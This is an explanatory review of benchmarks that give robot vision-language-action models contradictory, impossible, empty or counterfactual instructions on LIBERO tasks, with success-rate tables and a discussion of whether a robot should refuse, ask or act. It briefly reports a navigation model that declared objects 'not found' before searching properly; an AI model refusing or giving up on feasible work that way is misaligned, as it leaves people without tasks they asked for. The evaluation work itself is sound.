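# Contradictory instructions as a test of robot foundation models

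## Robot foundation models, the LIBERO tasks and how success is counted

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images, the robot's own state and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot arm. VLAs are a type of robot foundation model, and developers usually build them on models already trained on internet images and text. A contradiction benchmark tests whether the instruction affects what the arm does. The tester picks a task that the model does well, leaves the scene unchanged, and rewrites the instruction so that it is impossible to carry out in that scene.

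Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind, ICBench, in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*. In one task, a simulated table holds a plate, two identical black bowls and some other objects. The original instruction is to pick up one of the black bowls and put it on the plate. The edited instruction changes "black" to "white", although there is no white bowl. The robot still puts the black bowl on the plate, and the simulator records a success.

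This result is typical. Over ten tasks of this type, with fifty attempts at each, Physical Intelligence's model π0 completed the original task in 90.4% of attempts, its successor π0.5 in 96.2%, and a third model, OpenVLA-OFT, in 97.8%. OpenVLA-OFT had completed 97.6% with the proper instruction, so it had one more success in 500 attempts when asked for a bowl that did not exist. The way these models produce movement partly explains these results, as does what the simulator counts as success.

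### From pictures and words to movement

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes how one VLA, the 2.9-billion-parameter DeepThinkVLA, works. A vision encoder turns each camera image into image tokens, which are lists of numbers in the form that a language model uses for pieces of text. The instruction enters as plain text and also becomes tokens. A language model processes both kinds together. It writes a short passage of reasoning, a step that plainer VLAs skip, and then outputs an action chunk, here ten consecutive movements. The robot performs all ten, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle starts again.

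Hugging Face's *LIBERO*, a documentation page for the company's robot-learning library, lists the model's inputs as two camera views, one of the whole table and one from the wrist, and eight numbers for the position, orientation and opening of the gripper. The model outputs each movement as seven numbers between −1 and 1. Six of them shift and turn the gripper, and the seventh opens or closes it. The format has no way to signal that an instruction can't be carried out, so the closest the model can come to refusing is a series of movements close to zero.

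Developers usually fine-tune a general-purpose VLA before testing it, continuing its training on demonstrations of the test tasks. They release the result as a checkpoint, a particular set of trained weights. The training method is behavioural cloning. A person steers the arm through the task while a computer records every image and movement, and training then adjusts the network so that, given the images and instruction at each moment, its output is close to what the person did. Hugging Face's version of the data for forty tasks contains 1,693 demonstrations and 273,465 recorded moments, or about 160 moments per demonstration. With ten movements per chunk, the model would run about sixteen times per task.

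The instruction fits the scene in all of those demonstrations, because a person carried it out there. The training never includes a case where the right response is to hold still. It also doesn't force the network to use the instruction, because the network can match the demonstrator without it whenever the images alone determine the next action.

VLAs differ most in the last step, where the network's internal states become movement. OpenVLA and π0-FAST output actions as discrete tokens, one after another, as a language model does with text. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026), a second contradiction benchmark, classes both as tokenized autoregressive models, where "autoregressive" means that each token depends on the ones before it. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, instead uses regression to output continuous numbers directly.

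A third way is flow matching, which π0, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 use. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, a proposal for making VLAs more responsive to language, write out the version with which they train their own model. Call the demonstrated chunk of actions a₁ and a set of random numbers of the same size a₀. Training picks a point t between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

aₜ = (1 − t) a₀ + t a₁

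The part of the network that produces actions, the action head, receives the blend, the value of t and a condition C, which carries what the rest of the model has extracted from images and text. Its output v should be the direction from noise to demonstration, so the loss is the average of

‖ v(aₜ, t, C) − (a₁ − a₀) ‖²

For example, if the noise for one number in the chunk is 0.8 and the demonstrator's value is −0.2, the halfway blend is 0.3 and the correct output is −1.0. To move the robot, the action head starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps until it reaches a chunk of actions. The instruction can influence the result only through C. In π0 and GR00T, according to Lian and colleagues, C typically contains the states of all the input tokens, so the action head receives the words "white bowl" along with all the camera input.

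Some models learn to predict the world as well as to act in it. VLA-JEPA adds a latent world model, which learns to predict, in a compressed internal form, how the scene will develop. Fast-WAM is in the same class, and Hou and colleagues also place a model named UniVLA there. These models can belong to the other groups too, since a model that predicts the world still has to produce its movements somehow. Hou and colleagues give GR00T N1.7 a class of its own, "generalist robot foundation models", a name based more on its purpose than on its output.

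### The LIBERO tasks

The main contradiction benchmarks for VLAs take their scenes from LIBERO, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues built to study lifelong learning (*LIBERO*, 2023). They wanted to measure how a robot that learns one task after another carries knowledge forward and how much it forgets. They created 130 tasks by taking sentence patterns from a large collection of everyday human activities and filling them with objects available in the simulator. Human operators provided fifty demonstrations of each task. VLA researchers mostly ignore lifelong learning and instead fine-tune on forty of the tasks together, then test on the same forty.

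The forty fall into four suites of ten. Trinh and colleagues read the goals of all of them out of the official task files:

| Suite | An instruction from it | What has to become true |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | pick up the black bowl on the stove and place it on the plate | On(bowl, plate), in all ten tasks |
| Object | pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket | In(item, basket), with a different item each time |
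| Goal | put the wine bottle on the rack | ten different conditions, here On(wine bottle, rack top) |
| Long | turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it | usually two conditions together, here Turnon(stove) and On(moka pot, stove) |

In the Spatial suite, the instruction identifies one of the two identical bowls by its position. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share a single scene. Models therefore need the instruction much more in some suites than in others, so the choice of suite affects what can be learned from contradictory instructions.

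LIBERO also fixes where everything stands at the start of an evaluation. Its software guide, *Code Structures*, lists a folder of these starting arrangements. RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation*, the guide to a separate toolkit, gives about fifty per task, or about 500 rollouts per suite. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the starting arrangement to success or the step limit. The arrangements differ only slightly. In the one task file that Liu and colleagues print in full, the bowl and the plate may each start anywhere within a square of about five centimetres, and the cabinet within one of about two. Fixed arrangements are useful for a contradiction benchmark because the tester can run the same model twice from exactly the same start and change only the instruction.

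In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that their networks did no better when given task descriptions encoded by a pretrained language model than when given only an encoded task number. For those networks, which were much simpler than today's VLAs, the instruction worked as a label to tell one task from another, and its meaning added nothing measurable.

### What the simulator checks

Each task has a file that specifies the objects, their starting places, the instruction and the goal. The file that Liu and colleagues print belongs to a kitchen task outside the forty. With the object names shortened, the two parts that matter here are these:

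```
(:language open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it)

(:goal (And (Open top_drawer)
            (In black_bowl top_drawer)))
```

The first line is the instruction given to the model. The second part is the goal predicate, a condition that the simulator checks during the rollout. The two match only if whoever wrote the file made them match. Liu and colleagues define a task as a pair (μ₀, g), where μ₀ is the distribution of starting states and g is a function that takes the state of the simulated world, but not the instruction, and returns 1 or 0.

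Suppose a tester adds one word and tells the model to put the *white* bowl in the drawer. The file lists only a black bowl and a plate. The model receives the new instruction, but the simulator receives only the model's movements. If the arm opens the drawer and drops the black bowl inside, both conditions hold, g returns 1 and the rollout counts as a success. The same movements would count as a success even if the tester had sent an empty instruction. Zhang and colleagues use this property deliberately in ICBench, where the success rate under a contradictory instruction is the share of rollouts that complete the original task, so a higher rate is worse.

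The conditions are geometric. RoboVerse, a robot-simulation project, rewrote LIBERO's success check from scratch and reports that its version agreed with the original on all 130 tasks when it replayed the demonstrations. In that version, In(A, B) means that A lies inside a box-shaped region belonging to B. On(A, B), for two objects, means that A is above B, touches it and is roughly centred over it. A drawer is open once it has slid past one threshold and closed once it has passed another, and between the two it is neither. The conditions need to hold together only for a moment, because the simulation ends as soon as they all do. RLinf likewise counts any rollout that reaches success at least once.

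Even in the unedited tasks, the instruction and the predicate do not always match. In one Long task, the instruction is to put both moka pots on the stove, but the predicate also requires the stove to be on. In a Goal task similar to the kitchen example, the instruction is "open the top drawer and put the bowl inside", but the predicate tests only whether the bowl is in the drawer. These mismatches do little harm in ordinary use, because the model has learned from demonstrations that satisfied the predicate. However, a LIBERO success, even with the right instruction, is evidence that the objects ended up in the right places and only indirect evidence that the model used the instruction.

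### Ordinary scores are close to the ceiling

In 2023 these tasks were hard. Liu and colleagues trained three kinds of network on many tasks at once. On the kitchen task above, one of them succeeded in 5% of rollouts and the other two never did. Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on the similar drawer task in the Goal suite, and it succeeded in 96.7%. The two tasks are not identical, but the distance is typical of what has happened since. With ordinary instructions, recent success rates (in per cent) look like this:

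| Model | Reported by | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Zhang and colleagues | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | – |
| π0.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 97.4 | 98.4 | 97.6 | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Zhang and colleagues | 97.6 | 98.4 | 98.0 | – |
| π0.5, with further fine-tuning | Hugging Face | 97.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| π0.5, Physical Intelligence's own result | Hugging Face | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
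| A GR00T-style baseline | Lian and colleagues | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 |

Only the Long suite leaves much room for improvement, and two versions of π0.5 differ by 3.6 points on it. On the other suites, the differences are too small to rank the models. Hugging Face recommends ten rollouts per task, or a hundred per suite, so one extra failure lowers the suite score by a full point. It also warns that scores can shift by a few per cent between random seeds.

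Hou and colleagues ran eight released checkpoints with valid instructions and found success rates from 78.7% for OpenVLA to 99.0% for VLA-JEPA. π0-FAST, which like OpenVLA writes its actions as tokens, had the second-lowest rate at 83.4%. These rates differ from ordinary LIBERO averages because a task counts once for every contradictory version that Hou and colleagues made of it, and each model attempted each task from only five starting arrangements. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.3% of the valid cases, so when it fails under an edited instruction, the edit is the likely reason. But OpenVLA fails about one valid case in five, so some of its failures under a contradiction would have happened anyway.

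## What a robot should do with an instruction that does not fit the scene

To interpret the result of an edited instruction, a tester must first decide what the robot should do with it. LIBERO's goal predicate isn't enough to determine this, because the robot should still complete the original task after some edits but not after others. Suppose a table holds one black bowl, a plate, a wine bottle, a stove with nothing on it and a cabinet with no gap beneath it. The original instruction is to put the black bowl on the plate.

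| Type of instruction | Example | Right response | Should the bowl end up on the plate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "set the black bowl down on the plate" | Do the original task | Yes |
| Different feasible task | "put the wine bottle on the cabinet" | Do the new task | No |
| Absent object | "put the teapot on the plate" | Hold still and report that there is no teapot | No |
| Absent attribute | "put the white bowl on the plate" | Disputed: refuse, ask about the black bowl, or use it | Disputed |
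| False spatial relation | "take the bowl that is on the stove and put it on the plate" | Disputed, for the same reason | Disputed |
| Impossible action | "put the wine bottle under the cabinet" | Hold still and explain why | No |
| Self-contradiction | "put the bowl on the plate without moving it" | Hold still and ask which part to follow | No |
| Empty or nonsense text | "xxx" | Hold still and ask for an instruction | No |

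### Two warnings from 2025

In 2025, two groups reported that VLAs with near-perfect LIBERO scores failed in several of these rows. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) altered the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the surroundings and the instructions, and ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 fifty times on each task. It either paraphrased the instruction, with three new wordings per task, or asked for a different task made up of actions and objects from training and changed the goal predicate to match.

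Paraphrasing made almost no difference. In the Goal suite, OpenVLA succeeded in 98% of rollouts with either wording and π0.5 in 97%, while π0 went from 92% to 93%. On the new tasks, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded in any suite, and π0.5 succeeded in at most 4% of the rollouts of any one task. (The OpenVLA scores are surprisingly high. Others have measured under 80% for that model and about 97% for its variant OpenVLA-OFT, so Zhou and colleagues may have run the variant.)

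They then replaced the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with meaningless text, "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd". The arm made the same movements and put the salad dressing in the basket. Its path also stayed nearly the same when they moved the target object or took it away. When they put alphabet soup in its place and kept the instruction, the arm tried to pick up the soup.

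Zhou and colleagues show the meaningless instructions for one task, don't name the model, and report neither a success rate nor a distance between the paths. Their demonstration is good evidence that a VLA can complete a task with no usable instruction, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, worked on a larger scale, with ten models. They varied seven factors one at a time: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, and noise in the images. From the forty LIBERO tasks they generated 2,000 altered cases per factor. For the language cases, a language model rewrote each instruction while keeping the task the same. Some rewrites added irrelevant context and others replaced the names of things with descriptions. In one of these, "push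 the plate" became "propel the flat surface used for holding food". Success rates (in per cent) fell as follows for five of the models:

| Model | Original wording | Rewritten | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 49.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 33.2 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 15.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites together | 97.6 | 83.6 | 14.0 |

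The average loss across all ten models was 25.3 points. Only new background textures caused a smaller loss, and moving the camera caused a loss of about 62 points. The language losses are small only compared with those from the camera, and a model that ignored the words would have lost nothing, so the results do not fully support Fei and colleagues' conclusion that the models are largely insensitive to language and tend to ignore it completely. Odd wording may disturb a model's movements even if the model makes no use of the meaning. That would also explain why π0 lost 33 points here and nothing on the Goal suite in LIBERO-PRO, where the paraphrases were as mild as "grab" for "pick up".

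Two further experiments support their conclusion better. In the first, they sent an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, and only its score on the Long suite fell sharply. In the second, they changed both the instruction and the goal to a different item in the same scene. The success rate fell almost to zero. In nearly all the rollouts they examined, the arm reached for the original item. For example, it picked up the alphabet soup when the instruction named the butter.

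Models can reach this state through ordinary training. Lian and colleagues trained a model on images with the instructions masked, then tested it on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a different simulated benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions.

### Why unchanged success can be good or bad

A policy that always does the task it learned in a given scene, whatever the instruction, succeeds with both the original wording and a paraphrase. So does a policy that understands every instruction perfectly. A stable score under paraphrase is therefore desirable but can't tell the two apart. They differ when the right response is something other than the original task. Given an impossible request, for example, the first policy still completes the original task and the second doesn't. An unchanged success rate on that task, which looked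 like robustness under paraphrase, now shows that the policy isn't responding to the instruction.

OpenVLA's scores of 98, 98 and 0 per cent in LIBERO-PRO are what the first policy would produce. They don't prove that OpenVLA is such a policy, because a model could understand the new instruction and still score zero by fumbling the grasp. The rollouts that Fei and colleagues examined give more evidence, because in those the arm visibly did the old task. A contradictory instruction avoids the problem because the correct response takes no manipulation skill, and the tester measures directly whether the robot completed the original task.

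A tester can also make the opposite mistake. A model that loses half its successes whenever the wording is unfamiliar will also complete fewer tasks when the instruction contradicts the scene, so it will seem to have detected the contradiction. OpenVLA's 49.7-point loss came from rewrites that left the task unchanged. Before treating a drop in success as evidence of understanding, a tester therefore needs to compare it with the drop on a paraphrase about as unusual as the contradiction.

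### Refusing, correcting, or fetching the black bowl

One drawback of contradictory instructions is that researchers disagree about the right response. Zhang and colleagues, who built ICBench, hold that a model which uses language properly "should fail or abstain". This standard is easy to meet. If the instruction names a white bowl instead of the black one in the scene, an arm passes if it holds still, drops the black bowl on the floor or knocks over the wine bottle. If the instruction is to put the wine bottle under the cabinet, every outcome passes except putting it on top, where the original instruction said to put it. A household robot should meet a higher standard. But Zhang and colleagues designed ICBench to test whether words influence movement at all, and counting how often the robot completes the original task is enough for that.

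In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) want the robot to reject the instruction. Their benchmark, RAMA, has 14,412 instructions they call defective, 159 of them for testing, set on a simulated desk. They made many by swapping a word, for example changing "go push the blue block" to "go push the orange block" when there was no orange block. The white bowl would be a visual defect of this type, and the robot should decline that instruction and the one about the wine bottle. Each test begins with a defective instruction and continues with a chain of feasible ones. The success rate excludes the defective instruction, so it reflects how well the robot performs afterwards and gives no direct credit for refusing.

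Simply refusing an instruction that doesn't fit the scene is safe but not very helpful, since the speaker may not know what went wrong. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to answer such instructions. They want it to name the problem and, where it can, propose an alternative. In one example, the robot is told to close the blue safe in a scene that contains a jar. It should reply, "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean jar?" If the request is absurd, such as opening the top elephant in front of a chest of drawers, the robot should say it can't find an elephant and end the exchange.

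This works well for the white bowl, where the robot only has to ask whether the black one will do. The wine bottle request is harder to handle this way. The bottle and the cabinet are both there, so the robot has no missing object to report, and the request isn't absurd in the way the elephant request is. A useful answer would be that there is no room under the cabinet, perhaps with an offer to put the bottle on top. But the robot would have to judge the space beneath the cabinet, which is a different skill from checking a list of objects.

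The proposed alternatives also deserve some suspicion. Hsieh and colleagues count "I don't see a tree in the current scene. Do you mean jar?" as an appropriate reply, but someone who says "tree" is unlikely to mean a jar. The jar is just the object used in that scene's task. Once a model has detected that the instruction is wrong, it could get the correction right by always proposing the scene's usual task, which is the same reliance on the usual task that a contradiction test is meant to expose.

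Another view is that the robot should just fetch the black bowl, because people misspeak and misremember. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a cognitive science study in which people got an object's location wrong in about one of every seven attempts to recall it. The study doesn't show how listeners handle such mistakes, but it does suggest that a robot will often hear slightly wrong instructions. If someone asks for the white bowl and the only bowl on the table is black, a helpful person might well hand it over. The case is even stronger in ICBench's bowl tasks, where the instruction uses position to tell two black bowls apart. An edit that changes only the colour keeps the position, so "the white bowl on the stove" still points to exactly one bowl.

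Whether a robot should interpret the instruction charitably depends on why the speaker mentioned the colour. If the colour was only meant to help the robot find the bowl, the speaker wanted the black bowl. If the colour was a requirement, for example because a kitchen keeps its white bowls for people with allergies, fetching the black one could do harm. The instruction is the same in both cases, so a robot that knows nothing about the kitchen should ask when a mistake would be serious, and can reasonably guess otherwise.

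A charitable reading is much harder to justify for the wine bottle, because the listener has to suppose that the speaker said "under" and meant "on", which replaces the requested result with its opposite. With the bowl, the listener only has to overlook a wrong description of an object that the rest of the sentence identifies. No charitable reading justifies putting salad dressing in a basket in response to "xxx", or fetching soup when the instruction names butter and the butter is on the table.

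These last cases suggest that the models in the 2025 tests weren't interpreting instructions charitably. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well on the Object suite with an empty instruction as with the normal one, and it kept putting the black bowl on the plate when the ICBench instruction specified a white one. The two results come from different suites, so the link between them isn't certain, but the simpler explanation for both is that the model's movements don't depend on the instruction.

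The objection still matters for benchmark design. A future model might interpret "white" correctly, identify the only plausible bowl and fetch it for that reason. ICBench would give it the same bad score as a model that ignored the instruction. The impossible placement doesn't have this problem, because completing the original task is wrong on every view of what the robot should do. It makes sense to report the two kinds of case separately and to base the stronger claims on the impossible placements.

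Su and colleagues raise another difficulty, how a robot can know that something is absent. They study robots that move through buildings and receive an instruction about an object that isn't in the room the instruction names. The robot has to go to the room and search it before answering "not found", because one view of a room can't show that an object is missing. They multiply the robot's score by the share of the room's objects that came into view, so a robot that stops at the door scores low.

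Tabletop benchmarks mostly avoid this issue, but some LIBERO scenes include a cabinet with drawers. If the robot is asked for a white bowl in one of these scenes, the task file may show that there isn't one, but the robot's cameras can't see into a closed drawer. Opening the top drawer to look would be sensible, yet a tester who expects the robot to hold still would mark it as wrong.

### Why most of these models can't refuse

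Most VLAs could not give the replies that Hsieh and colleagues ask for, even if their internal states registered the contradiction. OpenVLA is built on a language model that can produce any text, but it was trained to output only actions. As Fei and colleagues describe it, the developers divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps and assigned the steps to the 256 tokens that the language model used least. They then trained it on more than 970,000 robot trajectories and computed the loss only on the action tokens, so the training did not reward sentences such as "there is no white bowl". OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers, so it cannot reply in words.

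Song and colleagues argue that this kind of fine-tuning also does lasting damage, because a network that learns robot movements often forgets much of its earlier language ability (catastrophic forgetting). A model that could once answer a question about a bowl's colour might no longer be able to. Their evidence is that an earlier VLA, RoboFlamingo, did only moderately well on reworded instructions, which fits the claim but doesn't test it directly.

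The remaining option is to hold still, but the demonstrations never include this as a response to an instruction. Even ordinary pauses may be missing. When Fei and colleagues built a training set of over 20,000 trajectories, they removed every action that didn't move the arm. If a contradictory instruction does affect a model trained on such data, the model will probably make a hesitant or misdirected attempt at something. This is a practical reason to accept failure as well as abstention in ICBench. If the benchmark required a spoken refusal, OpenVLA-OFT would score zero whatever it had understood, because the score would depend on its output format.

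Developers can give a model a way to refuse instructions, as Song and colleagues do with a special rejection token alongside the one that starts a movement. But this option alone isn't enough. When Su and colleagues added a "not found" option to an existing navigation model and trained it by imitation, it tended to give up before it had searched properly. A robot that refuses too early does well on impossible instructions and badly on ordinary ones, so a tester who rewards refusal also has to include feasible instructions. Su and colleagues pair every impossible instruction with a feasible one that has the same starting point and room.

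### What counts as a false premise

Many of these papers use the term "false premise", but they mean different things by it. Hsieh and colleagues use it for commands that refer to "objects, attributes, or relations not present in the environment", although in all their examples the missing thing is an object. Their project page, *IVA*, adds impossible actions. Su and colleagues use it for cases where the target object isn't in the room that the instruction names, though it may well be elsewhere in the building.

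Zhang and colleagues describe contradictions, which cover wrong attributes of the object, its destination or both, as well as spatial relations that can't be achieved. Song and colleagues describe the widest group, defective instructions, which includes nonsense, movements beyond the arm's reach and dangerous commands that a robot might be perfectly able to carry out.

The wine bottle under the cabinet is therefore a contradiction in ICBench and an impossible action on the *IVA* page, but it isn't a false premise for Su and colleagues, because nothing is missing from the scene. A model could detect every false premise in one paper yet have no training on the cases in another. Detection rates from two of these benchmarks are comparable only where their instructions are the same type.

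## Choosing scenes in which the instruction matters

A contradiction test assumes that the robot needs the instruction to identify its task. In many LIBERO scenes it doesn't, because training paired the scene with a single task and the objects on the table are enough to identify it. If a model puts the black bowl on the plate when the instruction names a white one, it may be unable to use language, or training on that scene may never have required it to. To tell these apart, a tester has to know how much each scene reveals about the task and how well the model does there without an instruction.

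### What each suite gives away

Trinh and colleagues counted the scenes in the official task files. The Goal suite has one scene, and all ten of its tasks are possible from the same starting arrangement. Only the instruction determines whether the model should turn on the stove or put the wine bottle on the rack.

The Object suite has ten scenes, one per task. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes each scene as containing a basket and six items the arm could put in it. A person seeing one of these scenes for the first time would need to be told which item to fetch, but a model fine-tuned on the suite could pick the right one without the instruction, because each target always appeared with its own set of other items.

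Trinh and colleagues count the Spatial suite as one scene, but its two identical bowls start in different places in each of the ten tasks, so a model can learn to recognise the task from their positions. The Long suite has nine scenes for ten tasks, so only one scene is shared by two tasks.

Lian and colleagues express the consequence as a bound. Let ℓ be the instruction, a the actions and v the camera images. Then

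I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side is how strongly the actions can depend on the instruction beyond what the images already determine. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the images are known. In the Goal scene, with ten equally likely tasks, this uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, at the start of a rollout. In the Object suite it is zero. In Long it is at most one bit in the shared scene and zero in the others. Where it is zero, the model could fit the training data equally well without the instruction, though that doesn't prove that the model ignores it.

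### Running the model with no instruction

Lian and colleagues checked this by training a model on all four suites with the instructions masked. It succeeded in 90.2% of rollouts on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, but 9.8% on Goal. On Object, it did slightly better than the same kind of model trained with instructions.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, took models trained in the usual way and removed the instruction only at test time. Their success rates (in per cent) were:

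| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0 | Normal | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | None | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0.5 | Normal | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | None | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT's score barely fell on Object but dropped to 10% on Goal. A model that did the same task every time would score about the same on Goal, since that task would be the right one in a tenth of the rollouts.

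Given these figures, a contradiction result means something different on Object than on Goal. If a tester asks OpenVLA-OFT for a teapot in an Object scene and it fetches the ketchup in 98% of rollouts, the tester learns that the model doesn't check the request against the scene. But the model does equally well with no request, so the result doesn't show how it would treat the word "teapot" in a scene where it had to read the sentence. A model that completes the original task in 98% of rollouts on Goal can't be ignoring the instruction, because without one it would succeed in only about 10%. It must have used enough of the edited sentence to identify the original task, then ignored the part that didn't fit.

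Every contradiction result should therefore come with a no-instruction control, which is a run of the same checkpoint from the same starting arrangements with the instruction removed. In ICBench's bowl tasks, which use the Spatial suite, π0 completed the original task in 90.4% of rollouts when the instruction asked for a white bowl. Fang and colleagues report that π0 succeeds in only 28.0% of rollouts on that suite with no instruction. Both groups measured 96.8% with normal instructions. So π0 needed something in the white-bowl instruction other than the colour. It may have used the phrase that gives the bowl's position, which the edit left intact, or it may need some familiar text to move normally.

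OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97.8% of the time with the white-bowl instruction and 83.2% with no instruction, so the scene alone could account for most of its successes. It is fair to say that OpenVLA-OFT ignores language in this suite, but inaccurate to say so of π0, even though their contradiction scores are only about seven points apart.

Another group's figures are a weak substitute for running the control. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) also sent empty instructions. Their results on Goal agree with those of Fang and colleagues: OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 12.0% of rollouts and π0.5 in 6.0%. On Object, however, π0.5 succeeded in 22.0%, compared with the 56.6% above. They ran only fifty rollouts per suite, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points. On Spatial, they found 58.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, while Fang and colleagues found 83.2%.

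The choice of checkpoint may explain the difference on Spatial. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT on that suite with gibberish or an empty instruction. A checkpoint trained on Spatial alone succeeded in 61 to 64% of rollouts, and one trained on all four suites succeeded in 82 to 86%. Fang and colleagues used a checkpoint trained on all four.

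A high score on the control shows that the scene is enough without words, but a low score is harder to interpret. π0 fell from 98.8% to 26.8% on Object without an instruction, but that doesn't show that it uses the words to choose the item. When Fang and colleagues gave it instructions for a different item in the same scenes, it never completed the new task and completed the original one in 45.0% of rollouts. An empty instruction, like odd wording, may just disrupt its movements. Testing whether the model understands the words requires an instruction for something else the robot could do.

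### LIBERO-CF: other tasks in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built such a test, LIBERO-CF. It keeps LIBERO's scene layouts and gives the robot a counterfactual instruction, meaning a feasible instruction for a task that training rarely or never paired with that scene. There are fifty tasks in four suites:

- CF-Spatial has fifteen tasks with objects that were only background in the original ones.
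- CF-Object has ten that ask for a different item.
- CF-Long has ten longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD has fifteen with objects that never appeared in fine-tuning. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution.)

Each model attempted each task fifty times.

Fang and colleagues use two measures to distinguish choosing the wrong object from fumbling the right one. The grounding rate is the share of rollouts in which the gripper touches the target object, and the success rate is the share in which it completes the task. They calculate each rate twice, once for the task in the instruction ("faithful") and once for the task paired with that scene in training ("biased"). The biased rates are the main advantage over LIBERO-PRO, where a score of zero on a new task did not show what the arm had done instead.

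The success rates below (in per cent) give the instructed task first and the original task second:

| Model | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1 / 80.7 | 0.0 / 97.6 | 0.2 / 54.4 | 0.1 / 81.7 | 0.4 / 78.6 |
| π0 | 34.4 / 19.1 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 1.1 / 63.1 | 2.7 / 52.9 | 9.6 / 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 24.4 / 56.9 | 5.8 / 66.8 | 15.8 / 50.4 | 6.9 / 69.6 | 13.2 / 60.9 |

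OpenVLA-OFT almost never followed the instruction and usually did the task it had learned for that scene in training. The grounding rates show that clumsiness isn't the main reason. Its gripper touched the instructed object in 4.7% of rollouts on average and the original object in 83.6%. π0.5 touched the instructed object in 30.8% and the original in 65.6%, and π0 was similar, at 28.8% and 63.0%.

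π0 on CF-Spatial is different. It touched the right object in 70.9% of rollouts but completed the task in only 34.4%, so much of its trouble there came after it had found the target. Contact is a generous measure, because an arm can brush against one object on its way to another. On that suite π0's faithful and biased grounding rates add up to 108%, so in some rollouts it touched both.

A fourth model, X-VLA, was an exception on CF-Long, where it completed the instructed task in 47.6% of rollouts and the original in 9.1%. On CF-Object it never completed the instructed task, and neither did OpenVLA-OFT or π0. How often a model reverts to the original task therefore depends on both the model and the scene.

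Fang and colleagues then removed the object of the original task from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the counterfactual instructions. Average success across the three models in the table doubled, from 20.0% to 40.0%, and the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. π0.5 improved most, from 24.4% to 54.4%. The familiar object had evidently been drawing the arm away from tasks the model could do.

Removing the robot's usual target also changes the scene in other ways. With one object fewer, there is less to bump into, and a badly aimed arm is more likely to touch the right object by accident. The test also leaves many failures unexplained, since OpenVLA-OFT touched the instructed object in only 31.9% of rollouts even when its usual target was gone. This fits with LIBERO-PRO, which found that the arm followed nearly the same path after an object was removed.

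Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot arm, using twenty demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each alternative. They varied the positions of the objects and made ten attempts per instruction. With a Coke, a Sprite and a Fanta on the table, and Coke as the usual target, the robot went for the Sprite in all ten attempts when asked and for the Fanta in nine. With three identical white cups, and the middle one as the usual target, it went for the middle cup in eight of ten attempts when asked for the left one and in seven when asked for the right. Ten attempts per instruction is a small sample, but the difference between the two scenes is large. A robot that seems to respond to language when the targets look different can still go for its usual target when they differ only in position.

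### Swapping instructions within a suite

A counterfactual task may require a movement that the model was not trained on. Xie and Alanwar reduced this problem on Goal by swapping instructions between tasks that share a scene. They kept the starting arrangement fixed, gave the model the instruction for another task that was possible there, and checked every task's goal predicates to see which task the robot completed. OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 0.4% on LIBERO-CF, completed the newly instructed task in 97% of episodes on Goal.

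Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Goal in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, which studies whether robots start moving without a usable instruction. They used twenty starting arrangements for each of the ten tasks and the same random seeds for every instruction. On two GR00T N1.7 checkpoints, the instruction again determined which task the robot carried out.

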